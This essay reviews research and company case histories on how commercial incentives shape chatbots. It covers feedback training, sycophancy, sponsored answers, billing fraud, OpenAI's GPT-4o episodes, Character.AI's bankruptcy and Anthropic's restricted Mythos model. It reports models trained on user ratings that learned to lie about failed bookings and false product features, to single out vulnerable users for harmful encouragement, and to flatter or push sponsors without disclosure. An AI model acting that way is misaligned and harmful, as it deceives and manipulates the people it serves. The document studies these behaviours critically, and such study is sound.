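Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies get these ratings for free, which makes them tempting to train on. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training can do to a small open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

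In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error the users couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In other settings, it learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, to steer undecided people towards harmful choices, and to agree with extreme political views. Before this training, the chatbot had mostly given safe advice.

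The researchers had set up these simulated users to reward bad answers, which most real people might not do. They therefore ran a version of the therapy conversations in which only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details about their character and encouraged their harmful habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company could easily miss this, because a reviewer reading 100 random conversations would expect to find only two vulnerable users and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

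Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language hardly changed. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. The booking chatbot then stopped lying about errors and instead learned to talk people out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

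Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after similar training. But Williams and colleagues did not study real users, so their results show what training does if some users reward harmful answers, not how many people do.

### From a good rating to a bad purchase

Researchers have since tested similarly trained chatbots on people. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) traced the effects of a shopping assistant's training through to what customers bought.

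Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. Liang and colleagues assigned a value of −1 to a purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement and 0 to buying nothing. The value of a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough had a value of 0.8.

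A customer who rates the chatbot straight after the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out. In simplified form, the rating reflects

Σₛ b(s) · U(s).

Here s is a possible fact about the product, such as whether it has 8K resolution, and b(s) is how likely the customer thinks s is after talking to the chatbot. U(s) is what the customer's decision is worth if s is true. The chatbot can raise this sum by changing b(s) without making the decision any better.

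If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer might become 90% sure that it does. At the lowest price, the customer would then expect the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0, so training on immediate ratings rewards the lie. If the customer rates the chatbot after the television arrives, the lie scores −1 and the honest answer still scores 0.

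Liang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A larger language model played the customers and produced the ratings. The researchers recruited 200 people online and had half use each copy. Participants could ask about a product's features and price, and received answers the models had generated beforehand. They decided whether to buy, rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product.

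| Result with real participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who used the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, yet at the end of the conversation they were just as satisfied as people who used the second. A company that compared the two chatbots by immediate ratings would see almost no difference.

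Nobody in this part of the study used the original model, so the results can't show how much of the gap came from training one copy on immediate ratings, which may have made it worse, and how much came from training the other on later ratings, which may have made it better. In the simulations, however, training on immediate ratings steadily reduced the value of customers' decisions. A real shop would have a commercial reason to correct the problem, because it would have to deal with returns. That reason is much weaker when a chatbot gives advice about a marriage or a career and the company never learns what happened.

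### Competing for customers, voters and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to beat competitors at writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each text. The researchers trained the models on the winning versions and, in one variant, also on the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked for deception and other harms in texts about 1,024 products, candidates or articles that the models hadn't seen in training.

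The clearest effect was in Qwen's social media posts. After training with comments, its posts beat those of the original model about 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. In one case, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post put the number at 80.

The evidence on sales is weaker. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from Llama models trained in different ways. The 14% rise was an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in 1,024. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and in two rounds the original and trained models had the same rate of deception.

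Competition didn't always increase deception. Llama's posts became more popular with the simulated audience while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by traits such as age and income instead of by biographies. Populist language and misleading sales claims increased again, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

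In 520 of 925 comparisons, people said the trained Llama model's product description would make them more likely to buy than the original model's would. They judged only this, so the result confirms the commercial gain but not the harm. El and Zou also tried to train one of OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI's system rejected the election material, but El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention.

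### Flattery and the people who prefer it

The best evidence on sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). It found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. This is a relative figure, so if people approved of 40 actions in 100, the models would approve of about 60.

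In an example reported by the technology news site The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had provided no bins. Strangers on Reddit may be harsher than a friend would be, which could exaggerate the difference between human and model replies. But *When the market asks no price* also reports that, on a related benchmark, models endorsed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases, depending on who was asking.

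Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, having published their plans in advance. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, people were less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict or to repair it. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view, which may explain the result.

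Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic model more, thought its answers were better, and said they would be more likely to use it again. A company that chose between the two models by user preference would therefore pick the one that made people less willing to apologise. The participants may not have known about this effect, so their preference doesn't show what well-informed users would choose. The experiments also measured intentions after brief use, and over several months people might tire of constant praise or stop noticing it.

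### Answers that favour a sponsor

Several teams have tested what happens when a company tells a chatbot to promote advertisers. OpenAI's policy is that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, so these experiments test a kind of chatbot that OpenAI says it won't offer.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models recommend flights. Hidden instructions encouraged but didn't require the models to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. Each model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, with 100 trials for each version of the test. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

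On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. When the researchers told the models to consider only the customer's interests, most became more favourable to users. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often, in many cases over 90% of the time, so a company can't assume that such an instruction will work.

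No model protected users in every situation. When Claude 4.5 Opus brought up a sponsored flight that the user hadn't asked about, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 never promoted a sponsored tutoring service to people who wanted help with a maths problem, while Claude did so in a quarter of its answers. In another test, someone in financial trouble asked for advice, and hidden instructions encouraged the models to promote payday lenders if this would benefit the user. Nine of the ten models recommended these very expensive loans at least 60% of the time, while Claude hardly ever did.

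The text and tables in Wu and colleagues' paper disagree about some of the rates, so small differences between models don't mean much. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) retested the main findings on twelve models and reports that users could remove the effect by adding an instruction of about thirty tokens to their request. The instruction worked on every model, except where the sponsored product was harmful. This is useful to people who suspect that a chatbot is biased, but most people have no reason to add the instruction.

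*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how sponsored answers affect people's choices. The researchers asked 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page and others a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so participants who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

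| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect, even in a chatbot. Telling the model to persuade people had a large effect, which labels didn't reliably reduce. Salvi and colleagues found that the models' success was most closely linked to how they treated the other books, which they described briefly or with added warnings. Readers can't learn from a label on the sponsored book that a rival has been described unfairly.

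It's less clear that participants ended up with worse books. They could exchange their book for one dollar, and 30% to 39% of each group kept it, with no reliable difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot made people really want the books. But since about two thirds preferred the dollar, the test could easily miss a difference if the books were modestly worse. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, but by only one point in the search group.

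*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that adding advertisements to a chatbot lowered its scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%. A company that checks only whether its model still answers questions correctly could therefore miss most of the ads' effect on users' choices.

### Longer bills and cheaper substitutes

API customers face a different problem, because they usually pay by the token and can't see how the provider counts. A model can split the same text into tokens in more than one way. For example, "repairs" might be one token or two ("repair" and "s"). *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider can profit by reporting a split with more tokens than the model produced, and presents an algorithm for doing so without arousing suspicion. At $50 per million tokens, reporting 1,100 tokens instead of 1,000 would raise the price of an answer from 5 cents to 5.5.

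The paper proposes charging by the character instead, which would remove any gain from misreporting the split. A provider could still make answers longer than necessary, although customers could see that. None of this is evidence that any provider has overcharged its customers.

A provider could also bill for an expensive model and use a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that this is hard to detect because the customer sees only the answers, and the substitute may be a smaller model from the same family. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), substitution is hardest to detect when a provider replaces only a small share of answers. At the earlier example's prices of ten cents and one cent an answer, replacing one answer in ten cuts the provider's costs by 9%.

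Researchers have developed audits that send many prompts to a service and compare the answers with those of the advertised model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested one on gateways, which give customers access to models from several developers. The audit flagged 78% of cases where a different model had answered every request, and only 8% of cases where the provider had slightly changed how random the answers were. But it also flagged 61% of cases where the same model was using a different amount of reasoning. Customers may well care about that too, since less reasoning is cheaper and can produce worse answers.

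*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests a similar audit on models from five families, including Claude and GPT. In such tests, researchers make the substitutions themselves so they can check the audit's accuracy. The results measure how well customers could catch a dishonest provider, but not how many providers are dishonest. They also mostly concern resellers and other intermediaries, which have less reputation to lose than the companies that develop the models.

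### How the experiments differ from real products

The training experiments used models far smaller than those companies now sell. A more capable model might be better at recognising that an answer is harmful, but also better at finding out what a particular user wants to hear. Simulated users add further uncertainty because, as El and Zou point out, real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented facts, which might make deception less profitable.

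The advertising experiments used leading models of the time and, in the book study, real people. Their main weakness is that researchers, rather than companies, wrote the instructions. A company could keep advertisements separate from answers, or test its instructions and drop those that led models to promote payday loans. It could also train a model directly on advertising revenue, which the researchers did not do. Salvi and colleagues chose sponsored books at random, while a real advertiser would try to reach the readers most likely to buy.

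Most participants used a chatbot only once, for a few minutes. The book study took about 11 minutes. Over a longer period, people might learn to distrust a biased chatbot, or come to rely on it and check its advice less. Companies could find out which happens, because their records let them follow the same users for months.

### When competition helps

Users can compare answers from several companies, which may protect them even if no company fully shares their interests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) derives conditions under which it does. The main condition is that some weighted average of the companies' goals is close to the user's own. Suppose a traveller cares equally about price and journey time, and one company's chatbot favours cheap flights while another's favours short ones. The average of the companies' goals matches the traveller's, so the traveller can gain as much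 from using both chatbots as from using one that is perfectly aligned. If every company earns more from expensive flights, no weighted average of their goals will remove this bias.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to users who want different things. If companies can adapt their models to each user and a similar condition holds, every user does about as well as they would with one perfectly aligned model shared by all. If each company must treat all users alike, competition can leave users with chatbots that tell them nothing useful, unless the companies' goals meet a stricter condition.

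In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the AI model used personal details to identify people it could manipulate. Personalisation helps in Collina and colleagues' model because users consider how each chatbot will behave when they choose among companies. But the book buyers mostly did not notice that a chatbot was steering them, and the participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred the model that flattered them. Competition for users like these could make flattery more common.

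## Case histories of chatbots: flattery, withdrawn models and advertisements

Experiments can show what a commercial goal does to a model, while case histories show what companies have done with the chatbots that millions of people use. These histories record the order of events and the reasons companies gave. They seldom establish a cause, because a company can have several motives for one decision, it writes much of the record itself, and no one can rerun the decision without the commercial pressure. Three questions make the cases easier to compare: what the company stood to gain, what users said they wanted, and what was good for users.

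Outsiders depend on companies' own accounts partly because companies publish little research on how their products affect people. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 were about safety or reliability. Only about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six company papers covered behavioural topics such as sycophancy, and none covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

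The count is rough because Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords such as "sycophancy" and "addictive", and could have missed studies that used other terms. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, links to a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on chatbots' psychological and social effects. Companies may also study such effects without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives discourage publication, since evidence of harm could reduce sales or support lawsuits. But they also blame a preoccupation with catastrophes that future models might cause, which has no obvious commercial motive.

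### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI's unusually detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked helpful when OpenAI tested it separately.

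OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In simplified form, the total reward for an answer y is

R(y) = Σₖ wₖ · rₖ(y),

where rₖ(y) is the answer's score on signal k and wₖ is the weight OpenAI gives that signal. Suppose someone asks whether to quit a job to sell a doubtful invention. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings get 30% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If they get 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes something similar happened: together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

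Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test that compared the ratings, choices and usage of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. The model also did well in automated tests of its behaviour. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but none of the automated tests it used to decide on releases measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, rather than well-meaning people whom the chatbot might encourage in a bad decision.

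Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold the update back based only on these impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Average ratings are a poor way to detect rare harm. Suppose an update raises the share of users who like their answers from 80% to 82%, but one conversation in a thousand now encourages something dangerous. Even if everyone in those conversations gave a thumbs-down, approval would fall by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

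OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions earlier, and announce even small updates.

Commercial pressure and measurement error could explain the episode equally well. A company that wants users to return has reason to prefer the version they rate more highly, and OpenAI chose that version despite its testers' doubts. But a charity that trained on the same ratings and had no test for flattery might have released the same model. OpenAI didn't mention revenue in its account. It had an obvious interest in describing the episode as a mistake, though it also volunteered the embarrassing fact that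 its testers had raised concerns.

Users' wishes are hard to summarise, because people in the A/B test liked the update, but many who received it days later complained. Those who complained may not have been the same people as those who liked it, or the flattery may have become annoying with repetition. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed paying too much attention to short-term feedback. People who preferred the flattering model in the sycophancy experiments had also used it only briefly.

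Complaints changed the outcome in less than a week, which supports the view that markets discipline developers. The complaints were possible because users recognised the flattery. If an update made ChatGPT only slightly more likely to take the user's side in a quarrel, it might do well in the same A/B test and few people would notice anything to complain about.

### Restoring GPT-4o and retiring it

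In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users complained because they wanted the old model's manner back. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, and that some people had become attached to its people-pleasing style.

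OpenAI (2026) later said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move work, such as developing creative ideas, to a new model. A novelist who has tried both models on the same chapter can judge well which one helps more. Someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort knows that losing it hurts, but may not know whether another year with it would leave them lonelier. Sudden withdrawal and continued access could both harm that person, and the strength of the protest doesn't show which would be worse.

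OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offered more personality and better support for creative work. The novelist had reason to doubt the claim about creative work, since Altman had admitted in the month OpenAI announced the retirement that GPT-5.2 wrote badly. The 0.1% figure may also understate demand. If it is a share of all users, and only paying users (one in twelve) could choose GPT-4o, then about 1.2% of paying users chose it each day.

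Even so, OpenAI had little revenue to lose by then. Suppose 500,000 subscribers used GPT-4o every day and a fifth of them cancelled a $20 monthly plan when OpenAI withdrew it. That would cost the company $24 million a year, less than 0.2% of its 2025 revenue. In August 2025, OpenAI had just withdrawn the model from everyone and couldn't know how many would leave. This may be why it backed down then but not in February. The August reversal is good evidence that users, mainly those who pay, can get a company to reverse a decision quickly.

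OpenAI's only stated reason for the retirement was that it wanted to focus on the models most people use. Cost is another plausible motive, because even a rarely used model ties up chips and staff. Safety is also plausible. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was facing lawsuits over users' suicides, including one in which the family of a 16-year-old said ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denied that its products were responsible for the boy's death.

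However, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API. It also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT less than a month later, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Both decisions look more like routine product changes than concern about one model's effects on vulnerable people. Safety could still explain GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT if OpenAI thought people were much more likely to become attached to the model there than in other companies' software.

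### Advertisements in ChatGPT

In a 2024 talk at Harvard University, Altman called advertisements a last resort for OpenAI's business. He postponed work on them, along with other projects, during the "code red" of December 2025, but OpenAI began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026. One of its researchers resigned over the decision.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test that shows advertisements to adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, but not to people on more expensive plans. Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI chooses advertisements using the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and their reactions to earlier advertisements, but it gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks. During the test, it would not show advertisements to people it believed to be under 18 or near conversations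 about health or politics. CMOtech reports that OpenAI also promised to always offer a way to avoid advertisements and said it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's most important promise is that advertisers don't influence the answers. Its system for choosing advertisements runs separately from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for matching advertisements. A second language model reads the conversation and picks candidate advertisements. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system infers what the person wants from several messages and holds an auction among advertisers.

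Even with separate systems, advertising could affect how OpenAI trains the model that writes the answers. If managers found that long product comparisons brought in more advertising revenue, they could train the model to write more of them without showing it an advertisement. Nothing in OpenAI's announcements suggests that it has done this, though outsiders would find it hard to detect.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI reported an annualized run-rate of $1 billion at the end of August. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers were using the service, up from 20,000 in late August, and OpenAI was expanding it to 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the run-rate at $3 billion, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached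 $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The run-rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season, and the $3 billion figure followed a spike on Cyber Monday.

Divided among the 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT without paying, $3 billion a year is about 23 cents per person a month. Some Go subscribers also see advertisements, so the average per viewer is slightly lower. At one cent an answer, as in the earlier example, 23 cents pays for 23 answers. A subscriber on a $20 plan brings in as much as 88 free users, so OpenAI loses much more when a subscriber leaves than when a free user does.

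OpenAI has formally kept its main promises but changed how it sells the space. In February it said that when several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. By the end of August, most campaigns used bids for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. In a typical auction of this kind, the platform multiplies each bid by the chance of a click. An advertisement with a 2% chance and a $1 bid is worth two cents, while one with a 1% chance and a $3 bid is worth three. The platform therefore shows the second, although the user is half as likely to click on it.

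OpenAI also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. In advertising, "native" usually describes promotions that resemble the material around them, so such advertisements could be harder to keep visibly separate from answers. OpenAI's list of what "will always remain true" about advertising in ChatGPT covers independent answers, private conversations and users' control. The list doesn't include the ban on advertisements near health topics, so OpenAI could relax that ban without breaking a permanent promise.

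In March, OpenAI reported that advertisements had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. These are the company's own measures, and reported trust might stay high even if advertisers influenced answers, because most readers in the ebook experiment failed to notice when a chatbot steered them. The opt-out could provide better evidence of what users want, because free users who know about it can choose between advertisements and a lower message limit. But people who keep the advertisements now might not accept later changes, such as advertisements that look more like answers.

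### Character.AI's users and investors

Character.AI is an app for talking to invented characters. Its users spent an average of about two hours a day on it, according to a sworn declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams, which gives no date for the measurement (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). The app's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, after a $150 million funding round led by Andreessen Horowitz (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

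Even two hours of use a day didn't make Character.AI profitable. In August 2026 the app took in $5.3 million from about 12 million monthly users, or 44 cents each. That is less than a cent an hour if each user really spent 60 hours a month on it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays Koebler's figures, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year, or about $7 million a month, which is 58 cents a user.

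While Character.AI relied on subscriptions, longer use mainly added to its costs, though it could also help keep subscribers and impress investors. In mid-2025 the company started selling advertisements, so longer use could also bring in more money. Advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million a month in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. Over the same period, the company also tried to cut costs by using cheaper chips and adapting open-weight models instead of building its own. Koebler argues that the company made the product worse and still failed to cover its costs.

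Some of the app's youngest users came to serious harm. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a romantic relationship with one of its characters, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). His family sued that October. Other families also sued, and the company settled several of the cases in January 2026. The settlements don't establish that the app caused the harm. But a child who spends hours with a chatbot that acts as a partner or therapist may want to continue even when it is bad for them, so heavy use is weak evidence that the app served such children well.

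Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats, and the rule took effect on 24 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) connects the decision with lawsuits and pressure from regulators. *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (Bloomberg Government) quotes Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, as saying he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation. Kentucky still sued the company in January 2026, and *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the case as the first of its kind by a US state. The Kentucky Attorney General alleged that the app lacked effective age checks, parental controls and adequate filters.

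Market discipline worked much more slowly on Character.AI than it had on OpenAI with GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but thirteen months passed between the Setzer family's lawsuit and Character.AI's new rule for minors. People irritated by GPT-4o's praise could recognise the problem and complain, whereas children attached to a character were unlikely to ask the company to remove it, and their parents often didn't know about the conversations. The harm became expensive for Character.AI only when courts and regulators intervened.

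Neglect of young users hurt investors too, but it doesn't fully explain the bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes Adams blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". According to Rijo, lawsuits and regulators had also scared away new investors. But computing and salaries together cost about $9.5 million a month in 2026. Even without legal bills, the company would have lost at least $4 million a month on its best monthly revenue. Koebler reports that the company said in its filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. Better protection for children might have kept investors willing to fund the company for longer, but wouldn't by itself have made it profitable.

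Some early investors may have done better than the bankruptcy suggests. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) reports that Google hired the company's founders and licensed its technology instead of buying the company. Such a deal can pay shareholders while the company continues with fewer of its best people. Investors' returns can therefore depend heavily on when they sell, and those who sell early may lose nothing if harm later ruins the company.

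*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that the winning bid for the app at the December 2026 auction was just over $32 million, and that Disney bid another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Together the bids equal about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation, and creditors must be paid before shareholders. State regulators were still opposing the sale ahead of a court hearing that month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

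The regulators object mainly to the sale of users' private conversations. The buyer had first offered $10 million for the company's data, and 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. They say it includes sensitive chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (both figures from Dupré). The company says it won't transfer the accounts or data of people under 18, but adults' chats remain part of the deal. While Character.AI hoped to keep its users, it had a commercial reason to protect their privacy. In bankruptcy it has to raise money for its creditors, and a buyer may pay more for the app if the chats are included.

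## Case histories of powerful models: withheld, delayed and released with looser filters

Flattery and advertisements mainly affect a chatbot's users, but a powerful model can also harm other people. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld or delayed the release of such models while preparing to list their shares. A company may delay a model because it lacks the chips to serve it or wants a reputation for caution, so a delay doesn't necessarily show that the company put safety before profit, even though it loses sales by waiting.

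### How to tell motives apart

An observation helps to identify a motive only if it is more likely under that motive than under the alternatives. To compare safety (S) with marketing (M) as the main reason for a decision, one multiplies the starting odds by a ratio that depends on the evidence E:

P(S | E) / P(M | E) = [P(S) / P(M)] · [P(E | S) / P(E | M)].

Suppose a safety motive and a marketing motive seem equally likely at first. A company would almost certainly publish a statement about safety in either case, so the statement leaves the odds even. Moving a hundred engineers from building models to security work is expensive. If the chance of such a move is 50% under a safety motive and 10% under a marketing motive, the move raises the odds to five to one in favor of safety.

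| Main reason | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Safety | Access depends on who customers are and what they do; the company gives up sales and also restricts its own use |
| Shortage of computing | High prices and usage limits for everyone; wider release as chips arrive, whatever the state of the safeguards |
| Marketing | Much publicity, but restrictions that cost little |
| Commercial pressure | Early release; looser restrictions when customers complain or rivals catch up, without evidence that the danger has fallen |

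The first three could each explain why a company withholds a model, while commercial pressure mostly works the other way.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous for general release. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, security holes unknown to a program's makers. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven partners that received access for defensive work, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They paid $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus model, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

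Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that it first needed safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would test them on a less risky Opus model. He thought the security risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

Richard Whaling, a researcher at the cybersecurity start-up Charlemagne Labs, shared the safety concerns but suspected that Anthropic also lacked the chips to serve such a large model widely (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). In the same article, Paulo Shakarian, a computer scientist at Syracuse University, called the project great brand-building and expected it to appeal to companies' chief security officers, who influence what their employers buy.

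Anthropic chose customers for their role in defending software and gave much of the usage away, whereas a company that only wanted to ration scarce chips could have sold access to whoever paid most. This favours safety as the explanation for the restricted access, although a chip shortage would also explain the high price and short list of customers. The evidence is not decisive, because large technology firms were also the customers Anthropic most wanted to impress.

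Later releases provide better evidence of why Anthropic restricts Mythos. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters against hacking and dangerous biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Mythos now costs only $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic still sells Mythos only to organisations it has vetted. A shortage of chips can't explain this, because Anthropic sells the same model to everyone else as Fable. A shortage could still have been a reason in April, when the model may have cost far more to run.

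Marketing doesn't explain the continued restriction well either, since most of the publicity came at the start. But the restriction now costs Anthropic less than it did in April, because customers who can't get Mythos can buy Fable. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. The speed could reflect fast progress on filters or pressure to earn money from an expensive model, and the release date alone doesn't show which.

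### The June suspension

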